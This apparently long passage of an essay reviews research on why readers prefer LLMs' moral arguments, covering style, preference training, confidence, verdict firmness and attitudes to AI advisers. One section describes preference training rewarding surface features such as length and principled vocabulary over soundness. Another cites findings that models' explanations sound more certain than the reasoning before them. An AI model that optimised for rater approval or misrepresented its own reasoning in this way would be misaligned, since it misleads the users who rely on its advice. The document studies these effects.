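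Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, favours an explanation based on content. He describes a study in which researchers told LLMs to use different persuasive strategies. Whatever the strategy, the amount of information in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Stafford concludes that LLMs persuade as anyone does, by citing evidence and making arguments. The finding is good evidence against the idea that LLMs persuade through some special wording. It doesn't show that readers assessed the information, because a long list of facts can impress someone who checks none of them. Facts also play a smaller part in many moral questions, such as that of the person selling a laptop to an uncle, who already knows both prices and what they promised.

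### How preference training can shape style

LLMs may have acquired their style partly from preference training. Suppose raters compare two answers to the laptop question. Both say to keep the promise and give the same reason, but one adds a sentence about respect and integrity. Some raters like the extra sentence and few mind it, so raters choose the longer answer in 55% of these comparisons.

The scoring model learns to predict which answers raters will prefer, and it gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. A 55% chance corresponds to a difference of about 0.2. The model receives only the text, and it will use any feature that tends to appear in winning answers. Length, clean grammar and words like "integrity" are easy to detect, and they can raise an answer's score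 on almost any question. Soundness is harder to learn because it depends on the details of each case, and sometimes on facts that the text does not contain.

The extra sentence adds 0.2 to the score every time, so once the developer adjusts the chatbot to score higher, a habit that raters favoured by only 55 to 45 can end up in nearly every answer. The chatbot may also overdo the habit. Raters might tire of a third sentence about integrity, but if they rarely saw one, the scoring model may still reward it. Developers can limit this by penalising the chatbot for writing too differently from before, or by correcting the scores for length.

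A principled tone is especially useful for earning high ratings on moral questions. Raters disagree about verdicts and mark down answers whose verdicts they dislike, but hardly anyone objects to a mention of dignity. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that answers invoking human rights, universal principles and the reduction of harm therefore earn high scores from both people and other AI systems. Models learn to associate moral dilemmas with this vocabulary, and they can do so without learning when a principle applies.

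The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Among the 13 models that Kasat and colleagues tested, those with general preference training used more words about rights, dignity and fairness than models trained mainly for coding. Their answers were also longer, averaging 241 words against 198. However, only one of the 13, Qwen3-30B Coder, is plainly a coding model, so the comparison may rest on a single case. Models trained to reason step by step wrote the longest answers (387 words), which suggests that preference training is not the only cause of long answers.

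### Moral reasoning or its vocabulary

Kasat and colleagues mainly asked whether LLMs reason morally or only sound as if they do. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages. People at the lowest two stages think about punishment and self-interest, those at the middle two about social expectations and rules, and those at the highest two about abstract principles. The study included one of Kohlberg's own cases, in which a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife.

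The researchers gave each model six dilemmas, worded the request in three ways and collected more than 600 answers. Other LLMs then assigned each answer to a stage, placing 86% at the top two stages, where Kasat and colleagues put about 20% of human adults. Only 10% of the answers were at stage 4, compared with about half of adults. Small models scored nearly as high as large ones, and each model stayed at nearly the same stage from one dilemma to the next. Some models, including Meta's Llama 4 Scout, also gave high-stage justifications for choices the researchers considered typical of lower stages.

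Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They believe training has taught LLMs the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it in people. They say their results support this explanation but don't prove it.

The results are convincing evidence that LLMs use principled language almost all the time, but weak evidence about how they reason. Two answers can both appeal to principles yet give quite different reasons, so a model that stays at one stage isn't necessarily ignoring the details of a case. The mismatch between justifications and choices is also hard to interpret, because Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their verdicts, and someone can argue for or against stealing the drug at any stage. The human baseline draws partly on the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded people's choices about self-driving car crashes but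 not their reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge a possible circularity. Kohlberg's top stages resemble what preference training rewards, and the LLMs that assigned the stages had been through such training. As a partial check, they point to the coding model, which they say scored lower than comparable general models. But in their figures, Qwen3-30B Coder averaged 5.33, higher than both the similarly sized general model Qwen3-32B (5.00) and GPT-4o (5.22). Across all the models, the type of training had no statistically significant effect on the stage.

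One of their secondary findings is more relevant to readers' preferences. The LLM judges tended to assign higher stages to models that wrote denser and grammatically more complex text. The judges may have been grading the prose rather than the moral reasoning, as Warren and colleagues suspect human raters do.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) describes a different mismatch, found in models' answers to trolley problems. The models relied more on duties and rights when reasoning before a verdict, and more on consequences when explaining it afterwards. The explanation a reader sees may therefore differ from the reasoning that came before the verdict.

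### Separating the wording from the reasons

Style can't be completely separated from content, because wording carries meaning. The student in Aharoni and colleagues' robbery case wrote that the man took the money "just to feed his addiction". The word "just" implies that the addiction is no excuse, and a more formal version might lose that. GPT-4 wrote that the robber violated a right, which on many views of rights means that he could not justify the act by showing that he needed the money more than the victim did. "He hurt someone" doesn't imply this. Even Carrasco-Farré's two sentences about the cat differ in content, though he says they have exactly the same meaning, because only the longer one mentions that the cat was looking for comfort.

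Some stylistic qualities, such as clarity, are also merits. An explanation is meant to make something clear, so readers are right to prefer the clearer of two explanations. But they would be mistaken to conclude that its author is more virtuous or that its verdict is more likely to be right.

An experiment could still separate the effect of the reasons from that of the style well enough to be useful. Researchers would take pairs of passages like those of Aharoni and colleagues and list the reasons in each. For every case, they would then produce four versions, presenting the student's reasons and GPT-4's reasons in each of the two writers' styles. All four should be rewrites of similar length, so that no version has the advantage of being an original. People who don't know the purpose of the study would list the reasons in every version, and the researchers would discard any version that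 had added or lost a reason. New participants would then rate the passages blind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers rate the all-student version 4.0 on a seven-point scale and the all-GPT-4 version 4.8. If they rate the student's reasons in GPT-4's style 4.6, and GPT-4's reasons in the student's style 4.2, then wording accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8-point gap and reasons for 0.2. If they rate both mixed versions 4.0, then GPT-4's wording and reasons raise the rating only when combined.

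Rewriting would be the hardest step. An LLM is the obvious tool, but *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (2025) found that 12 LLMs changed the moral expressions in texts they modified, and that the amount of change depended on the task and the instructions. Human editors would therefore have to check every passage and probably rewrite some themselves.

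Researchers have tried parts of this design. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri had GPT-3.5 make justifications by an earlier model, davinci-002, read more like human writing by shortening them and adding typing errors. They asked 77 new participants whether they agreed with the rewritten justifications and with human ones. In dilemmas where the reader would have to harm someone directly, such as by pushing a person off a bridge, participants no longer favoured the AI's justifications. Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that linguistic quality probably influences agreement.

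The data do not fully support that conclusion. Participants had shown no statistically significant preference for davinci-002's justifications before the rewriting. The clear preference was for a newer model, davinci-003, whose justifications the researchers did not rewrite. Within the original sets of texts, neither length nor typing errors predicted whether people agreed. Shortening a justification can also remove a reason, so a change in agreement would not have shown that style was responsible.

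*Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models* examines the opposite rewrite, from human to LLM. The researchers collected arguments that had failed to persuade readers of a given ideology on a debating website, and had LLMs rewrite them with close attention to style. They found evidence that LLMs make arguments more effective for liberals without special guidance. This suggests that wording can matter when a person supplied the original argument, but the topic was ideological debate, and the benefit may not extend to other readers.

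Meincke and colleagues tried to match GPT-4's style to Appiah's by giving it one example reply to imitate, and participants still slightly preferred GPT-4. One example may not have been enough to make GPT-4 write like Appiah, however, and the researchers did not run a version without it, so the effect of the imitation is unknown. They note that earlier research with no example reply had produced similar results.

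Kilov and colleagues provide the best evidence that style is not the whole explanation. In their messier cases, which included irrelevant facts, LLMs lost their advantage over ordinary people in identifying what mattered, although the models presumably wrote as fluently as before. If the models' ratings had depended only on style, the irrelevant facts should have made little difference.

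## Clear verdicts and black-and-white framing

Readers may prefer an LLM's moral arguments because they leave little room for doubt. Reynolds (2024) proposed a version of this idea in *AI's moral musings seem more convincing than humans'*, a report in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest on the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues. Participants favoured GPT-4 more strongly on moral transgressions, such as the robbery, than on conventional ones, such as the T-shirt at the funeral. Reynolds suggested that serious wrongs may lend themselves to "black and white explanations", which AI may be better at giving, whereas breaches of custom call for knowledge of subtle social rules.

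This could explain the ratings only if readers trust moral statements more when the statements are more absolute, and LLMs make absolute statements more often than people do.

### The gap between moral and conventional cases

Participants compared five pairs of passages about moral transgressions and five about conventional ones. Scores for each type could range from −5 to +5, with negative scores favouring GPT-4. The median score, averaged over the ten questions about quality and agreement, was −0.90 for moral transgressions and −0.40 for conventional ones. If there were no ties, participants favoured GPT-4 in about 59% of the comparisons on moral cases and 54% on conventional ones.

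Reynolds's conjecture therefore concerns a difference of a quarter of a pair. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part (p < 0.001). But there were only five cases of each type, and the test does not account for chance in which cases the researchers picked. One or two weak student passages about robbery or arson could have produced the gap, and it might not appear with ten other acts.

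Aharoni and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite explanation, that GPT-4's justifications in the moral cases may have been "more impartial and nuanced" than the students'. Nobody rated the passages for nuance or for how black-and-white they were, so the experiment supports neither explanation over the other.

The robbery passages, which the researchers printed as their example, do not fit either explanation well. The student begins "The act is wrong because he hurt an innocent man", GPT-4 begins "This act is wrong", and neither passage contains a hedge. The student's is arguably starker, since it describes an innocent, hard-working victim and a robber who had bad intentions from the beginning. GPT-4's passage has a more impartial tone but is hardly nuanced, since it considers nothing that might count in the robber's favour.

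The gap could also have arisen without any difference in style. Everyone agrees that the robbery was wrong, so readers could focus on which explanation was better. They probably agreed less about the man who wore a skirt to the office. Readers who reject a passage's verdict will tend to rate it lower even if the explanation is good. If some readers reject GPT-4's verdict and others reject the student's, the average preference shrinks towards zero.

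### Clarity, certainty and oversimplification

People use "black-and-white" to describe several different qualities. An answer is clear if the reader can easily tell what it recommends and why, certain if it expresses no doubt about the verdict, and oversimplified if it leaves out something that matters. Four possible replies to the person selling a laptop to an uncle show that an answer can have some of these qualities without the others.

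| Reply | Clear | Certain | Leaves out something important |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep your promise. A deal is a deal." | Yes | Yes | Yes, the uncle may not mind |
| "Keep your promise, unless your uncle says he doesn't mind." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You should probably keep your promise, though your uncle may not mind and I don't know how badly you need the $100." | Yes | No | No |
| "There are many perspectives here, and only you can decide." | No | No | Yes, nearly everything |

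Readers have good reason to value clarity, but whether they should value certainty depends on the case. Robbing someone at gunpoint for drug money is certainly wrong, and an explanation that expressed doubt about this would be worse. A preference for certainty does no harm in Aharoni and colleagues' moral cases, because the certain answer is also the correct one. In the laptop case, it could lead readers to choose "a deal is a deal" over the better second reply simply because the first has no conditions attached.

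### How the instructions made GPT-4 sound surer

Some of GPT-4's directness came from the researchers. When they asked it for shorter passages, they told it to "answer the question as directly as possible", an instruction the students did not receive.

The editing also made the passages sound more certain. Without its first three words, "In my opinion, this act is wrong" reads like a statement of fact. The researchers cut such phrases so that participants would judge content rather than form, but GPT-4 had used them in almost every answer, so the cuts probably changed its passages more than the students'. Someone who asked GPT-4 the same question at the time, without telling it to be direct, would have received a longer answer that sounded more tentative than the one participants rated.

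Selecting the best student passages partly offset this, because the raters would probably have dropped indecisive ones.

These choices could explain part of the overall preference for GPT-4, but they could not by themselves explain the gap between moral and conventional cases, because the researchers gave the same instruction and made the same cuts in all ten cases. A simple follow-up would be to have new readers rate how certain each of the 20 passages sounds, then check whether GPT-4's lead was larger in the pairs where it sounded much more certain than the student. With only ten pairs, this check would detect only a very strong relationship.

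### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating an adviser's confidence as evidence of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks given a 70% chance of rising rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. In an early report on the research, Wake Forest University (2001) reported that two thirds would rather hire that adviser.

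The preference seems to have rested partly on a mistake. If one adviser gives a stock a 90% chance of rising and another gives it 65%, both expect it to rise, so they are either both right or both wrong. Yet Price and Stone found that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought the adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many of the adviser's judgments they thought had been correct.

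Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that people rely on the heuristic more when feedback about an adviser's accuracy is missing or hard to obtain. Moral advice hardly ever comes with such feedback. The laptop seller may find out whether the uncle was hurt, but nothing that happens later will show whether breaking the promise was wrong. If the heuristic works the same way for moral questions, an adviser's confidence should strongly influence whether people accept the advice.

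Confidence may not persuade people in moral arguments the way it does in stock-picking. A confident stock-picker might have studied the company, which the client can't quickly do. Readers of a moral argument about a robbery have the same description of the robbery as its author, so they have less reason to take confidence as a sign that the author has information they lack.

Even for forecasts, people accept more uncertainty than the heuristic suggests. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Some advisers predicted that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, and others put "I am not sure" before the same prediction (Chicago Booth, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*). Participants judged the unsure advisers less favourably,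 but they did not penalise advisers for saying that the Cubs had a 57% chance or were "more likely" to win. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

The evidence is mixed. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research in which people more often chose advisers who gave more precise estimates. They also note that people tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when feedback on accuracy is scarce.

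A moral adviser cannot sensibly say that breaking a promise has a 57% chance of being wrong, but can express similar uncertainty in words. "I'm not sure, but I think you should keep your promise" expresses doubt about the adviser's own competence, while "You should probably keep your promise" puts the doubt into the advice. If the 2018 results carry over to moral questions, only the first phrasing would lower readers' ratings. Readers would then want an adviser who seems to know the subject, but would be willing to hear that the answer is uncertain. That would count against the black-and-white conjecture, at least in its simple form.

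Some readers distrust confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence. This difference appeared across financial advice, product performance and sports results, but disappeared when the situation seemed to allow certainty. This suggests that even reflective readers would not object to a flat verdict on an armed robbery, but might object to one on the laptop. The robbery is therefore a poor case for learning how confidence affects ratings of advice on hard questions.

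Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. A moral adviser might gain credibility by being certain about the robbery and hesitant about the skirt. This effect probably did not help GPT-4, because each participant read its passages on all ten acts but learned only after giving these ratings that one passage in every pair came from the same author.

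### Trust in people who keep to moral rules

An absolute moral statement may also win trust because of what it suggests about the speaker's character. Someone who thinks promises are binding, whatever they could gain by breaking them, is easier to rely on than someone who decides each time whether keeping a promise is worth it. In 2016 the psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported five studies in which participants saw people who made typically rule-based judgments, such as refusing to kill one person to save several, as more moral and trustworthy than people who accepted the trade. Participants also put more trust in the rule-based group in economic games.

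Everett and Simon Myers later studied artificial moral advisers, AI systems used or designed to help people with moral questions. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies in which more than 2,600 participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones. Trust was particularly low when the AI based its advice on utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their overall consequences. Participants knew the adviser was an AI, so the result may partly reflect what people expect of machines.

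Keeping to a rule is different from being confident. "Keep your promise, because promises matter" and "take the $300, because it does more good" are equally firm, but only the first appeals to a rule. If readers trust the first adviser more, it is because of the content of the advice, not its certainty. An adviser can also apply a rule hesitantly.

This research therefore does little to explain the ratings of GPT-4's passages. In the robbery case, rules and consequences support the same verdict, and GPT-4 cited both, writing that the robber violated the victim's rights and that the act had "negative consequences". Trust in rule-keepers would matter more in the laptop case, where the promise and the extra $100 favor different choices.

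Some evidence also suggests that tone has a limited effect on trust. PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which a chatbot answered a moral dilemma either by accepting a trade-off or by refusing to cause harm, and participants rated its competence, benevolence and integrity. The report concludes that no single conversational cue guaranteed trust. Liew and colleagues list displays of confidence among the cues that make an LLM seem more human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice. The two claims are compatible because people can see an LLM as human-like without trusting it.

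### How often language models take sides

The conjecture also requires LLMs to give firmer verdicts than people do. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) surveyed 28 models on 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Each scenario offered two actions. Most models chose the commonsense action in the obvious cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, although some had clear preferences even there.

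On this evidence, most models in 2023 were black-and-white mainly where the case was. But Scherrer and colleagues calculated uncertainty from how probable each choice was, which differs from how uncertain an answer sounds. Imagine a model that recommends the white lie in half its replies and condemns it in the other half, each time without a hedge. By the statistical measure it is as uncertain as it could be, yet every user receives a confident verdict. (Small changes in wording can also flip a model's verdict.)

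Later studies found models more decisive than people when two options compete. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers asked which of two patients with different characteristics should receive a transplant. Human respondents were sometimes undecided, but the models hardly ever were. The researchers argue that indecision can be reasonable, since it may show that someone recognises a conflict or wants to think further. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar results from the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars. Larger models tended to favour the same outcomes as people did overall, but their preferences were almost fixed where people's were a matter of degree.

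Everyday dilemmas are closer to what people ask chatbots about. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the spread of human and model judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The two matched closely when people mostly agreed and much less well when they did not. This is consistent with models being too decisive about contested cases, but does not establish it. If people split evenly over the laptop, a model that always sided with the uncle would match them badly, but so would one that sided with him only somewhat too often.

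Models look less black-and-white when they have more than two options. Choi and colleagues added a compromise and a reframing to each dilemma, and GPT-5 often chose one of these over the two original options. When people preferred an original option, GPT-5 also chose an original option in 50% of the cases classed as "Advisor" and 35% of those classed as "Agent". When people preferred an added option, GPT-5 did too in 80% and 66% of cases, with the agreement mainly on compromises. These figures may overstate how much GPT-5 favours compromise, because it wrote some of the added options itself and models in this study strongly favoured its suggestions. Still, they suggest that some of the decisiveness in other studies comes from offering only two options. A compromise is not always possible, as when two patients need the same kidney, but in the laptop dilemma the seller could ask the uncle whether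 he would mind.

Counting hedges such as "perhaps" seems a more direct way to measure certainty. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compares the hedging in models' written reasoning with the hedging in the explanations they then give. The explanations contained 31% less hedging for QwQ-32B and 34% less for DeepSeek, but only 3% less for Anthropic's Claude. Users who read only the explanation from QwQ-32B or DeepSeek would therefore see text that sounds more certain than the reasoning that preceded it.

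Hedges are poor evidence of careful or open-minded thought, however. QwQ-32B hedged most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words, and its explicit verdicts usually came late in the text. But the content of its reasoning leaned towards a verdict earlier than any other model's, and it did the least to check that verdict. Claude committed to a verdict latest and did the most checking.

It can also be hard to tell whether an answer takes a side at all. For *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a person and the AI model Claude Opus classified 116 answers, a sample weighted towards difficult ones, and agreed on 87.9%. They disagreed on about 14 answers, each time over whether the answer took a side. In the 91 answers that both thought took a side, they always agreed on which one. Any figure for how often LLMs give clear verdicts therefore depends on who classifies the answers.

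Balanced wording can also hide a one-sided answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets out standards, drawn from interviews with senior experts, for judging whether a model's answers are neutral. On "should" questions, a model ought to present the positions evenly without steering the user. An answer that claims "nuance" must also have genuinely complex content, because the word can hide a one-sided reply. The same caution applies to the suggestion that GPT-4's passages won because they were nuanced, since readers may reward an answer for sounding nuanced, as they may for sounding sure.

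The evidence suggests that LLMs are firmer than people when they must pick one of two options, but the evidence that they are firmer on the open-ended questions people usually ask a chatbot is much weaker. None of these studies measured whether readers thought the firmer answers were better. The black-and-white conjecture could still be true for cases like the robbery, but there is little reason to extend it to hard dilemmas.

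### Questioning Delphi

A firm verdict is not enough to win everyone over. The Allen Institute for AI built Delphi to answer moral questions with short judgments, training it on a large collection of people's moral judgments called the Norm Bank. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, many people find Delphi's answers intuitive, but critics objected that the judgments it learned from came from a narrow range of people, and that its developers presented it as a future source of moral judgments when it could only represent the ones in its data.

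Momen, De Visser and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, asked participants to question Delphi and decide whether it was morally competent and trustworthy. Delphi appeared either as a humanlike robot or as a web page. Participants rated both versions highly for moral competence and trustworthiness, but they faulted Delphi because it could not justify its judgments. They also had little intention of relying on such a system in the future.

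People can therefore rate the quality of short verdicts highly without wanting to use the adviser. The study measured ratings and intentions, not whether Delphi persuaded anyone or changed what they did. It is also unclear how much the lack of reasons caused the reluctance, because no version of Delphi gave any. Participants might have been just as unwilling to rely on a system that gave reasons, since Aharoni and colleagues' participants were mostly reluctant to ask any chatbot for moral advice.

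Participants sensibly complained that Delphi did not justify its verdicts. If Delphi told the laptop seller only that breaking the promise is wrong, the seller could not tell whether it had considered that the uncle might not mind. Reasons would give the seller something to check and might show that the verdict was oversimplified. Current chatbots nearly always give reasons, so they avoid this complaint even when their reasons are poor.

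## What changes when readers know or believe the author is a machine

In blind comparisons, readers often prefer an LLM's moral arguments to a person's. Yet when researchers ask people in advance whether they want moral guidance from a person or an LLM, most choose the person. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported an early version of this reluctance in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). Gray also helped run the later study in which GPT-4o's advice outscored Appiah's.

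Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, say the aversion seems to come from a belief that AI has no inner experience. People may doubt that a machine that has never felt let down can judge how a broken promise would feel to someone.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Bigman and Gray studied machines that make moral decisions, whereas readers in a blind comparison judge a piece of writing and still make the decision themselves. People may also underestimate how well machines write moral arguments. To find out how beliefs about the author affect readers, researchers have to record those beliefs, or tell readers who wrote the text, and then see how they respond to it.

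### Guessing the author

*A moral Turing test* appeared in August 2026, but Garcia, Qian and Palminteri ran the experiment in early 2024 with two models from the GPT-3.5 era, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Thirty people answered 60 short scenarios with a yes or no and a reason, and each model gave 30 answers to each scenario. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley.

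Another 230 people, most of them in Britain, read about 45 answers each, roughly half of them by an LLM. Each of three groups read human answers mixed with one kind of LLM answer: davinci-002's, davinci-003's, or davinci-002's reworded by an LLM to look human. For every answer, participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. The researchers averaged the two agreement responses into one score, so the study measured agreement, not perceived quality or persuasion. Participants knew from the start that machines had written some of the answers, and they earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

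They guessed correctly 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% with davinci-003, so the newer model's answers were, if anything, easier to spot. Rewording davinci-002's answers made them harder to identify, and in personal dilemmas accuracy fell below 60%, though it stayed above chance.

With the first two groups combined, whether participants agreed more with answers actually written by people or by LLMs depended on the scenario. They agreed more with people's answers to questions that had no moral content, more with the LLMs' answers in personal dilemmas, and about equally with both in impersonal ones. In all three kinds of scenario, participants agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written.

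### How both results can hold

People can agree more with AI text and still agree less with text they think is AI, because they often guess wrong about which text is AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers see 100 AI texts and 100 human texts and guess correctly 70% of the time. The table shows how many texts they agree with.

| | Guessed human | Guessed AI | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts | 27 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 69 of 100 |
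| Human texts | 49 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 58 of 100 |
| All texts | 76 of 100 | 51 of 100 | |

These readers agree with more of the texts written by AI than by people (69 against 58), but with far fewer of the texts they think AI wrote than of those they think people wrote (51 against 76). They think people wrote the AI texts they like best and AI wrote the human texts they like least.

Garcia and colleagues believe something similar happened in their study. They suggest that readers treat humans as their own group and AI as outsiders, and so deny the machine credit for moral reasoning they approve of. But the researchers acknowledge that in personal dilemmas, where the contrast matters most, the greater agreement with AI and the bias against it came from different participants. Only those who read davinci-003's answers clearly agreed with the AI more than with people, and they showed no clear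 bias against answers they believed were an AI's. The strong bias appeared among those who read davinci-002's answers.

It is also uncertain whether believing that an AI wrote something makes people disagree with it. Participants formed their own beliefs about each author, so the disagreement may have come first. Someone who reads that it is fine to push a man off a bridge may think "no person would say that" and guess AI. Or the same words may have caused both the disagreement and the guess. Only an experiment that assigns what readers are told about the author can separate these explanations.

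### Clues to a machine author

Participants tended to attribute longer answers to an AI, and answers with typing errors or the word "I" to a person. These were reasonable clues, since the LLMs wrote more, made few errors and used the first person less. But participants kept using typing errors as a clue in the reworded set, where human and AI answers had about the same number of them.

To find other clues, Garcia and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict readers' guesses from the words in each answer. The word "appropriate" was among the strongest signs that an AI had written an answer and that readers would guess it had. The question in each scenario was whether an act was appropriate, and the LLMs often repeated the question before answering it. Asked about abandoning a man by the road to protect a car's leather upholstery, davinci-003 answered that it was not appropriate to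 do so because "human life is more important than material possessions", a reason few people would bother to state. Words that signal a chain of reasoning, such as "additionally", also pointed to an AI.

In the reworded set, words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "sacrificing", did too. Readers seem to have expected machines to count lives. The LLMs did use such words more often, but they were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several, and in personal dilemmas davinci-003 was less willing. Readers may therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the LLMs' moral views from a real difference in wording.

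People also agreed less with answers that used words like "lives" and "deaths". The wording may have little to do with this, because those words appear mostly in answers to the dilemmas where people reject the proposed sacrifice anyway.

These clues may not help anyone recognise a current model. Garcia and colleagues say their detection rates are specific to that generation of LLMs, and they think the bias against text that readers believe is AI-written is the result most likely to last. They did not preregister their predictions, and nobody has yet repeated the study with newer models.

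### Telling readers who wrote it

Meincke and colleagues did control what readers knew. In their main experiment, 642 people each saw five of the 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column. One group read only the dilemmas and said whether, in the letter writer's place, they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. Another group read Appiah's advice and GPT-4's with truthful labels and picked GPT-4's as more useful 46.8% of the time. The last group, the 212 people already described, read the advice without labels and picked GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

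The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that reading the advice overcomes much of people's reluctance, though Meincke and colleagues accept that the wording of the questions may explain some of the increase. The question changed from which adviser people would prefer to which text was more useful. Someone could sensibly want a human adviser and still find the chatbot's reply more helpful.

The last two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the gap of about seven percentage points between them is a fair measure of the labels' effect. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), and it turned a small lead for GPT-4 into a small lead for Appiah. But the effect was modest, and readers who knew which text was the AI's still chose it nearly half the time.

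The labels named both authors. Participants' ratings of usefulness, on a seven-point scale, suggest that this helped Appiah as well as hurting GPT-4.

| Average rating | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's advice | 5.05 | 4.90 |
| Appiah's advice | 4.94 | 5.18 |

These averages are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Labelling raised Appiah's rating by 0.24 and lowered GPT-4's by 0.15, but the drop for GPT-4 was not statistically significant. The apparent aversion to the machine may therefore be partly respect for a human expert. The effect might be smaller if the comparison were with advice labelled as an ordinary stranger's.

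In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who read the advice chose GPT-4 less often than people who chose between the advisers without reading it. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether to move beach gear that someone had left unattended. Appiah gave clear directions in them, while GPT-4 was more abstract. His directness seems to have helped him, though four cases are too few to establish a rule.

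### Distrust of machines that count lives

Myers and Everett kept the advice the same and changed only how they described the adviser. In the first of their four studies, 1,008 people in Britain read sacrificial dilemmas and gave their own verdicts. In one dilemma, a person must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers will not find the people hiding with it. In another, someone can divert poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one person. An adviser then recommended the sacrifice for the sake of "the greater good", or rejected it because "killing people is just wrong". The researchers told half the participants that their advisers were human experts, and told the other half that the advisers were AI systems.

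Participants trusted the AI less than the human who gave the same advice, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and said they would put more blame on someone who followed its advice. These responses measure attitudes to the adviser and its users, but not how far the advice changed anyone's view of the baby or gas cases.

Trust also depended on the advice. Participants distrusted advisers, human or AI, who recommended a sacrifice on utilitarian grounds when the victim's death was the means of saving the others, as with the baby. When the death was a side effect, as with the gas, they trusted the utilitarian advisers more. Much of this was because people trusted advisers who agreed with them. After the researchers adjusted for that, participants put more trust in the advisers who opposed the sacrifice, in both kinds of case.

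The later studies found that people expect AI to give utilitarian advice. According to the University of Kent, people also trust AI less for being more utilitarian. A reader might therefore distrust a chatbot before reading its answer, even if the answer turns out not to be utilitarian. That distrust would have been misplaced for the LLMs in *A moral Turing test*.

This expectation can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the first study could see the advice and still trusted the AI less, even when it said that killing is just wrong. They may have thought it was right by luck. The more people agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser about other problems, but agreeing with an AI did not raise their expectations in the same way. The difference was small, but it fits the view that AI can produce a good answer without understanding it. If people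 do think this way, one good answer will build less lasting trust in a chatbot than in a person.

The distrust of utilitarian machines may also depend on the stakes and on whether the machine sounds competent or warm. In the chatbot experiment that PsyPost describes, participants facing severe dilemmas saw a competent-sounding chatbot as having more moral agency than a warm one, particularly when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. In milder cases, participants tended to trust the warm chatbot more.

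### A machine with nothing to gain

People's beliefs about machines can also make them trust an AI more, because they may think it has no personal stake in the outcome. An executive who checks whether suppliers use forced labour may want to overlook what she finds because using the cheaper supplier raises her bonus, whereas an AI doing the same check receives no bonus.

In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) compared people's reactions to AIs and humans in moral compliance, which means applying moral rules that somebody else has set. In one study, 259 people read about a shoe company that had given this job to either an AI or an executive. Those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the shoes (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). In a study about a bank, participants suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives than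 the executive (3.02 against 4.36), and this difference statistically accounted for part of their better opinion of the bank.

A further study tried to confirm that motives explained the AI's advantage. The researchers told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics, expecting the advantage to disappear. Willingness to buy fell sharply, but by about the same amount for both, so the AI kept its small lead. The researchers infer that people deeply believe humans are self-interested. However, participants still suspected the executive more, so the two never seemed equally selfish and the study could not properly test the explanation.

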